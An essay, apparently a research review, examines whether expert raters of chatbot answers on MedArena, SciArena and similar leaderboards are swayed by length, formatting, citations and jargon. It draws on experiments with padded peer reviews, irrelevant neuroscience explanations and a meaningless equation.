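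Bold text might matter because most clinicians appear to have skimmed the answers. They took an average of 2.5 minutes to vote on a pair, but the median was 55 seconds. Two answers of typical length total about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,350 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Only about one vote in ten took that long, so most of these clinicians must have skimmed unless they did much of their reading while the answers were still appearing on the screen.

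Wu and colleagues cite the voting times as evidence that clinicians are more attentive than the public, who typically spend a few seconds on a vote. Clinicians may well be more attentive, and 55 seconds may be enough for someone who knows what to look for. A doctor who wants a dose can find it quickly if it is in bold, and it is reasonable to prefer that answer. But the same doctor may stop reading before reaching an error in the plain text below.

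SciArena's votes can't show whether researchers respond to formatting as clinicians do, because Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and had another model clean up whatever formatting remained. In the French votes on Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 88% higher odds on MedArena. But the two regressions cover different languages, models and sets of features, so the difference doesn't show that clinicians care more about bold text than the public does.

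Layout is a larger part of the product when a chatbot delivers a finished document. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals grade work by AI models and by people in the same industries. Its experiments varied the models' reasoning effort, instructions, supporting software and context. Any of these can change a document's substance as well as its appearance, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of layout on the graders. Favoring better layout wouldn't necessarily be a bias, since a client who pays for a slide deck expects it to be readable.

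### What style control does to the rankings

On MedArena, adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from second place to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third. (These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the order doesn't show how current ones rank.) The ratings with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable.

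The correlation does not show how much the gaps between models shrank, because it stays high when they all shrink together. The adjustment for style cut Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was near the bottom, from 257 points (1139 against 882) to 161 (1093 against 932). Gemini's expected share of votes against Claude fell from 81% to 72%. Style therefore accounted for more than a third of the lead, although each rating is uncertain by roughly 50 points either way.

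Style had little effect on which models clinicians ranked highly, but it changed how strongly they seemed to prefer them by a fair amount. A hospital choosing between these two models would pick the same one with or without an adjustment for style, but with the adjustment it might be less willing to pay extra.

A ranking adjusted for style still doesn't measure correctness. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Search agents checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons in its text arena, and a model's accuracy was only weakly related to its popularity. Arena points out that a long answer full of facts can seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing errors. The votes came from the general public, and the check covers only claims that a search can verify. Nobody has yet published the same analysis for voters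 with known expertise, where it would be more informative.

### Citations that support the claim

Citations may be a surface cue that sways experts. Clinicians and scientists are trained to look for sources, and a list of references looks scholarly even when the papers don't say what the answer claims.

The researchers voting on SciArena were less swayed by the number of citations than the public was. Zhao and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.039 for citation count, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena. They then had an AI model, o4-mini, judge whether each citation supported the answer.

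| | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the answer | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant (on SciArena, also contradicting ones) | −0.154 | 0.27 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers penalised irrelevant ones. This is stronger evidence than the weights on length that experts and the public judge answers differently, because inconsistent voting or a smaller unit can shrink a weight but cannot change its sign.

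That doesn't prove that the researchers checked the references, because an answer that misuses its sources is likely to have other faults, and voters may have rejected it for those. SciArena's answers cite scientific papers, some of which a researcher will recognise by title, whereas Search Arena's citations lead to web pages that the voter would have to open. Scientists and laypeople alike might do better with familiar sources than with unfamiliar ones. The result also depends on how accurately o4-mini identified the relevant citations.

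MedArena adds little on this point. The weight for having citations was 0.113, with an interval from −0.096 to 0.316. Only three of the 12 models could cite web sources, so the regression could hardly separate the effect of citations from other effects of those three models. About 10% of the clinicians who explained their votes mentioned references or up-to-date guidelines. One liked having references for further reading, and another noticed that a reference didn't exist.

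### Depth of detail and technical vocabulary

Clinicians could add a reason to their vote, and did so 153 times. An AI model sorted the reasons into five categories. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. The abstract of the MedArena paper states that clinicians cited both detail and clarity of presentation more often than accuracy, but in the detailed results only the depth and detail category ranked above accuracy.

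Voters judged answers differently depending on the task. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons they gave on questions about clinical documentation, and presentation made up 60% on questions about communicating with patients. These percentages must rest on few votes, since only 153 reasons were divided among six kinds of question. Still, they make sense, because a template for a medical note has to include every section and an explanation for a patient has to be clear.

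Wu and colleagues argue that "detail" must mean more than extra text, because length had no significant weight of its own. This argument is weak because the estimate of that weight is uncertain. Some comments are specific, such as that one answer broke down the causes better, but others say only that an answer was more detailed. A clinician who writes this may have found the extra information useful or just noticed that there was more of it. At least one clinician called an answer unwieldy and asked for a brief one.

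Technical vocabulary could impress specialists the way fluent prose impresses laypeople. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes, mostly in engineering, between OpenAI's o3 and other leading models to find out why o3 did so well on SciArena. They credit o3 with fuller explanations of the papers it cited, more precise professional terminology, clearer structure and broader coverage.

These are the researchers' interpretations of a winning model's answers, not reasons the voters gave. Because o3 usually won, anything it did regularly would look like a strength in such a sample. Exact terms can also make an answer better by removing ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues looked at 100 cases in which a top model lost or voters disliked both answers. Common faults included misused terminology, missing detail and claims that conflicted with the cited papers. At least some voters seem to have noticed whether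 the technical terms were right.

The substitution hypothesis predicts that experts reward jargon even when it adds nothing. To test this on these sites, researchers would need to count the technical terms in each answer and separate the useful ones from the decorative ones, much as Zhao and colleagues separated supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Neither site reports a weight for vocabulary.

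### Expert voters and expert-level prompts

Arena's Expert leaderboard shows that models rank differently on demanding prompts. On 1 December 2025, with style control applied, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440, a gap at which Claude would be expected to win 65% of the votes between them.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder questions could also produce them, even with the same voters, because models that answer easy questions equally well may differ on hard ones. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9, as would be expected if the questions were harder. LMArena also gives no separate weights for length or formatting on these prompts. The scores therefore can't show whether the voters resisted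 surface cues, even if they were all experts.

Scale's data are better suited to that question, because people with known professions vote on the same site. Gu and colleagues found that a voter's profession helped to predict the winner even after controlling for style (a likelihood ratio of 392.62 with 209 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The result held when they also controlled for the topic of the prompt. On coding tasks, for instance, software engineers favoured Claude's 4.5 models more than other voters did. Those other voters included people in data, IT and cybersecurity, many of whom presumably write code too, so the contrast with laypeople may be larger.

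With more than 100,000 votes, even a small effect can be highly statistically significant. If profession made no difference, the likelihood ratio would be about 209 on average. The actual value is 184 higher, which by a rough calculation means that knowing a voter's profession typically shifts the predicted chance of winning by about two percentage points.

The test doesn't show whether professionals care less about length. Its 209 extra terms would be consistent with estimating separate ratings of 20 models for each of 12 professions (19 × 11, with one model and one profession as the baseline), but only one set of style weights for everyone. If so, doctors who disliked long answers would just appear to prefer models that write less. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, users as a whole strongly favour longer and more formatted answers, so there is a large preference that could differ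 by profession.

Scale could do this by giving each profession its own weights on length and formatting. It would also have to allow for difficulty, because professionals ask harder questions in their own fields. Of the legal questions from legal professionals, 50.7% were of high difficulty, as were 61.2% of the medical questions from medical professionals. A hard question may need a longer answer, so a doctor who prefers one for that reason could look more biased toward length than a patient with a simple question.

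## Randomised tests of whether experts are swayed by padding and irrelevant technical detail

The regressions on the voting sites could only estimate the effect of length by itself. An experiment can test it directly by giving some experts a text and others the same text with worthless material added. Researchers have done this with peer reviews, explanations of psychological findings and research abstracts, but apparently not yet with chatbot answers rated by both experts and laypeople.

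### Peer reviews padded to nearly three times their length

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers took ten submitted papers, picked one review of each at random, and lengthened it by hand without adding anything useful. They began each text box by restating its heading as a sentence, repeated the summary in the sections on strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the multiple-choice questions in the text, and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

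The raters were 458 researchers who had handled other papers at the same conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who each oversee many papers. Goldberg and colleagues chose people whose own publications resembled the paper in question, a fairly strict standard of domain expertise. None of them had seen the original reviews. Each received one paper with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random, and scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also rated their agreement with four statements about the review on a five-point scale. They knew the study was about how people evaluate reviews, but not that it concerned length.

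| | Rise in average score from padding | Chance that a padded review outscores the original |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7 points) | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all the required aspects (5 points) | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback (5 points) | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations well (5 points) | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows adequate understanding of the paper (5 points) | 0.25 | 57% |

The percentages compare one random rating of the padded version with one random rating of the original, counting ties as half. If padding had no effect, they would be 50%. The 95% confidence interval for overall quality is 60% to 69%.

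The experts raised the padded reviews' scores most for coverage. Some of that may be fair, since a review with the abstract copied into it contains a full summary. But they also raised the scores for support and understanding, even though repeating a criticism doesn't support it any better and copying an abstract doesn't show that the reviewer understood it.

Xu and colleagues' data couldn't show whether their specialists took length as a sign of completeness, but the machine learning researchers evidently did, at least in part.

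### How much quality the padding was worth

A rise of 0.56 on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much good and bad reviews normally differ. Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 evaluations of unaltered reviews and fitted a model that splits each score into the review's quality, the evaluator's leniency and a residual. In that model, one standard deviation of quality corresponds to about 0.76 points.

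Padding therefore raised a review's score as much as an increase in quality of about three quarters of a standard deviation would. An average review, once padded, would score like one that is better than roughly 77% of reviews. The ratio b/c measures this trade-off between length and quality, which is large here. It may be an underestimate, because "quality" in the model means whatever evaluators agreed on. If they all liked long reviews, the quality measure already includes some of that preference.

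The experts gave some weight to substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers for a medical journal received a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws, although the relation was only moderate.

Seniority may have slightly reduced the effect of padding, which raised meta-reviewers' scores by 0.39 points and reviewers' scores by 0.58. But there were only 124 meta-reviewers, and chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

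Knowing the paper better might also have helped, since these raters were reading it for the first time. But familiarity can also bias raters. Authors presumably know their own papers best, and they scored reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues had matched these reviews for length and for the scores other people gave them.

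The confidence interval accounts for the choice of raters but not the choice of reviews, so ten other reviews, padded in other ways, might have produced a larger or smaller effect. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that experts are not immune to padding. Experts who worked in the paper's field and had the paper in front of them gave the same content higher marks when it was padded.

Without lay raters, we can't say whether experts resisted the padding better than other people would have. Someone who doesn't know machine learning could hardly judge whether a criticism was sound, and might rely much more on length. A layperson might also have found the padded version tedious.

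### Irrelevant neuroscience and graded expertise

The best-known experiment comparing levels of expertise, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), tested whether irrelevant information about the brain makes an explanation of a psychological finding more satisfying. It did not test the effect of length itself.

One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gave a cause, that people have trouble imagining what someone else might know. The bad one, that people make mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Each explanation also had a second version, which added that brain scans had traced the curse to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. This addition sounds scientific but doesn't explain why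 the mistake occurs.

The raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Adding it to good explanations lowered the experts' ratings.

These additions also made the explanations longer, so the novices might have been responding to length. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a later study with 322 people, tested the two effects separately and found that length and irrelevant neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying.

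The original study had only 48 experts, so its result needed checking. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design online with lightly edited versions of the same 18 findings. The 430 participants each rated up to four explanations from −3 to 3 and reported their own expertise on a six-level scale. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, but they recruited fewer than the 1,000 people they had hoped for.

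They fitted an equation much like the one for b and c, adapted to a rating scale. The odds of a higher rating were about twice as high for a good explanation as for a bad one. The effect of the irrelevant neuroscience depended strongly on expertise (p < 0.001). The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Level of expertise | People | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating | Its weight relative to a good explanation |
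|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 | 1.4 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 | 1.0 |
| University degree | 112 | × 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 | 0.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 | −0.8 |

Among people whose education ended with high school, an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings of a text as much as an actual explanation did. Among neuroscientists, it lowered them. The notes to the published coefficients give a reference level that would reverse these effects, but only the reading used here matches the results that Väth and colleagues describe. The equation assumes that the effect changes by the same amount at each step, so the six figures are points on one fitted line, not six separate measurements.

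As with the irrelevant citations on SciArena, the change of sign means that inconsistent rating can't be the whole explanation.

However, the lower of the six levels differ in general education, and only the top two require knowledge of neuroscience or a closely related field. Most of the effect had already disappeared among people with a degree in natural sciences, many of whom had presumably never studied the frontal lobe. General scientific training may make people suspicious enough of impressive vocabulary to ignore it, even outside their own subject.

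The 2008 experiment points the other way, because its students were still swayed by irrelevant neuroscience after taking a course in the subject. But in a classroom version that Väth and colleagues ran over many years, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated a good explanation 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. That version only tested explanations of the curse of knowledge, and it took place in a lecture on good scientific practice, where students may have been on their guard.

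### Resisting jargon without judging explanations better

Developers want experts to ignore irrelevant material and to separate good explanations from bad ones more sharply than novices do. Väth and colleagues had predicted this sharper separation, but found no significant sign of it in the online replication. Some experts with years in academia gave two or three points to explanations that merely repeated the finding.

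This falls short of showing that expertise makes no difference. Only 84 people were in the top two levels, and the gap between good and bad explanations was modest across all participants, with average ratings of 0.89 and 0.20. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, so they had little trouble telling the two apart.

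The finding being explained may affect ratings as much as who is rating the explanation. Average ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. In the classroom, where students rated explanations of a single finding, the pattern became stable only after about 400 had taken part.

There is also some doubt about how much jargon appeals to people. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild but highly significant effect of neuroscience on laypeople. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tested the broader claim that people like irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. They found no such effect in three preregistered experiments, even though their materials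 were similar, and sometimes identical, to the original ones. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, and may be changing over time.

If laypeople are no longer swayed by this kind of jargon, experts have less of an advantage over them. Wilson and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the neuroscience findings, because they tested a broader idea and included other sciences, but it is a reason to check whether an effect found in 2008 still holds for raters in 2026.

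*The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2015) finds little support for the separate claim that brain images are unusually persuasive. It also points out that Weisberg and colleagues, whose study people sometimes cite for this claim, never tested images.

### An equation that meant nothing

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, compared people with postgraduate degrees in different fields. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science, and suspected that people there admired mathematics they couldn't follow.

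He took the abstracts of two published papers, one on how a foraging people share food and one on how a prison record affects job seekers. He added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random for each participant. The sentence, taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times, presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

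Two hundred people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the quality of both pieces of research from 0 to 100. The table gives the average rating for the abstract with the equation minus the average for the abstract without it. The intervals are calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the equation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
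| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The average advantage across all 200 people was 4.7 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it differed significantly between fields. Only 16 people had medical degrees, too few to establish the claim in Eriksson's abstract that the effect was absent in that group. The interval for the group includes both no effect and an effect larger than the one in the humanities and social sciences.

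The two abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences were closer to the subject than the mathematicians and engineers, yet they were the ones the equation impressed. Knowledge of the planted material, here mathematics, seems to have protected people, rather than knowledge of the topic. But the humanities and social sciences are a broad category, and few of those 84 people can have been sociologists of employment or anthropologists who study foraging.

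People who had read more research were no less swayed by the equation either. It raised ratings at least as much among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

This would mean that a physician hired by a developer may discount irrelevant medical terms but still be impressed by an irrelevant statistical formula in the same answer. Weisberg and colleagues' result fits this account, since the irrelevant material was neuroscience and neuroscientists resisted it. The natural scientists in the later replication fit it less well, unless their training was close enough to neuroscience to help.

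Eriksson acknowledges that he didn't test the mechanism. People with technical degrees may have differed from the rest in something other than mathematical training, such as how suspicious they are of a sentence that doesn't belong. Participants also reported their own degrees, for a task that paid 50 cents. And a reader who can't check an equation can reasonably count it in the paper's favour. Published abstracts rarely contain random formulas, so a mention of a model is normally some evidence that the researchers did more work. It was misleading in this experiment only because Eriksson had added an irrelevant one.

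### The Dr. Fox lecture

The most famous demonstration of experts being taken in by style is also the weakest. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Fox" on mathematical game theory and the training of physicians. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), they hypothesised that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if the content was meaningless. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators who heard it found it clear and stimulating, and none noticed that it was nonsense.

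The original study had no control group. Nobody heard the same actor give a sensible lecture or deliver the same nonsense in a dull voice, so we can't tell how much his manner added to ratings that a polite audience might have given anyone. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and rejected the conclusion that the lecturer had seduced his audience into believing they had learned something. Even if the original conclusion is right, it doesn't show how game theorists would have reacted, because the listeners were experts in other fields.

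A later experiment with 207 students varied both the content of a lecture and the liveliness of its delivery. According to an abstract reprinted in Discover's *NCBI ROFL boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69*, students' ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. But students who saw the lively lectures also did better on a test afterwards, so their higher ratings were partly deserved. Presentation can help people take in content, so a preference for polish is not always a mistake.

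### From reviews and explanations to chatbot answers

Like chatbot answers, peer reviews run to a few hundred words, mix claims with advice, and require subject knowledge to judge. Chatbots also pad in some of the ways that Goldberg and colleagues did, by restating the question or closing with a summary.

Each researcher saw only one version of a review, whereas people who rate chatbots usually see two answers side by side. Repetition is easy to spot when a shorter text with the same content is next to it. Even GPT-4 usually rejected the tripled answers in Hu and colleagues' test, which were lengthened about as much as these reviews, and experts comparing two answers might well do the same. But seeing the answers side by side wouldn't protect experts from padding that adds new but useless material, which is probably more common in real answers.

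Comparing texts directly may not help raters resist jargon either. In the meta-analysis of neuroscience explanations, the effect was stronger when the same people saw material both with and without the neuroscience. A rater choosing between two texts looks for differences, and the technical sentence is easy to spot.

In peer review, evaluators may also see length as a sign that a volunteer took trouble over the paper, and they may reward that effort, especially if they write reviews themselves. A long chatbot answer takes no such effort, so experts who know they are rating a chatbot have less reason to be grateful for length, and the effect could be smaller than with reviews.

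Goldberg and colleagues' raters also knew that nothing depended on their scores, and the researchers mention that people might take more care if something did. The raters didn't need the review for anything, whereas a clinician on MedArena who is looking up a dose for a patient has a reason to resent 500 words of repetition.

The explanations in the neuroscience experiments resemble chatbot answers less closely. They were only two or three sentences long, so nobody had to skim, and the additions were harmless. A chatbot answer can run to several hundred words and contain an error that matters, and the planted-error experiment suggests that how closely people read affects whether they notice one. An expert who dismisses a superfluous sentence about the frontal lobe in a short paragraph may not reach a similar one in a long answer.

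### The trial nobody seems to have run

The obvious next step is to vary the length or formatting of chatbot answers at random, keep the content fixed, and have domain experts and laypeople rate the same versions. As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have done this, though some recent studies include parts of the design.

- *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had experts compare answers from four AI systems in an identical layout, so that the look of an answer couldn't identify its source. The researchers treated a second mode, which showed citations, as secondary, partly because raters might judge quality by the sources. Equalising the layout removes one surface cue but leaves each system's answers as long as they were.
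- *What Users Cannot See* had laypeople rate 90 emotional-support replies written under different chatbot personas. Clinically trained raters judged 60 of the same replies. The personas changed what the replies contained as well as their manner, and the researchers didn't vary length separately.
- *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) randomly assigned people to read responses or hear them. That isolates one kind of presentation, but the researchers recorded the length of the responses instead of manipulating it, and the comparison was between text and audio rather than between experts and laypeople.

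A proper trial would need to be fairly large because it would have to detect a difference between padding's effect on experts and its effect on laypeople. Padding raised the scores the researchers gave by about half the usual spread between evaluators of the same review. Suppose it raised laypeople's scores by three quarters of that spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial in which each person rates one answer would need about 500 people in each of four groups (experts and laypeople, each with padded or original answers). Having everyone rate several answers would reduce the number considerably. Goldberg and colleagues enrolled 7,740 people in their study, 458 of them in the experiment on length, so recruiting enough experts is at least possible.
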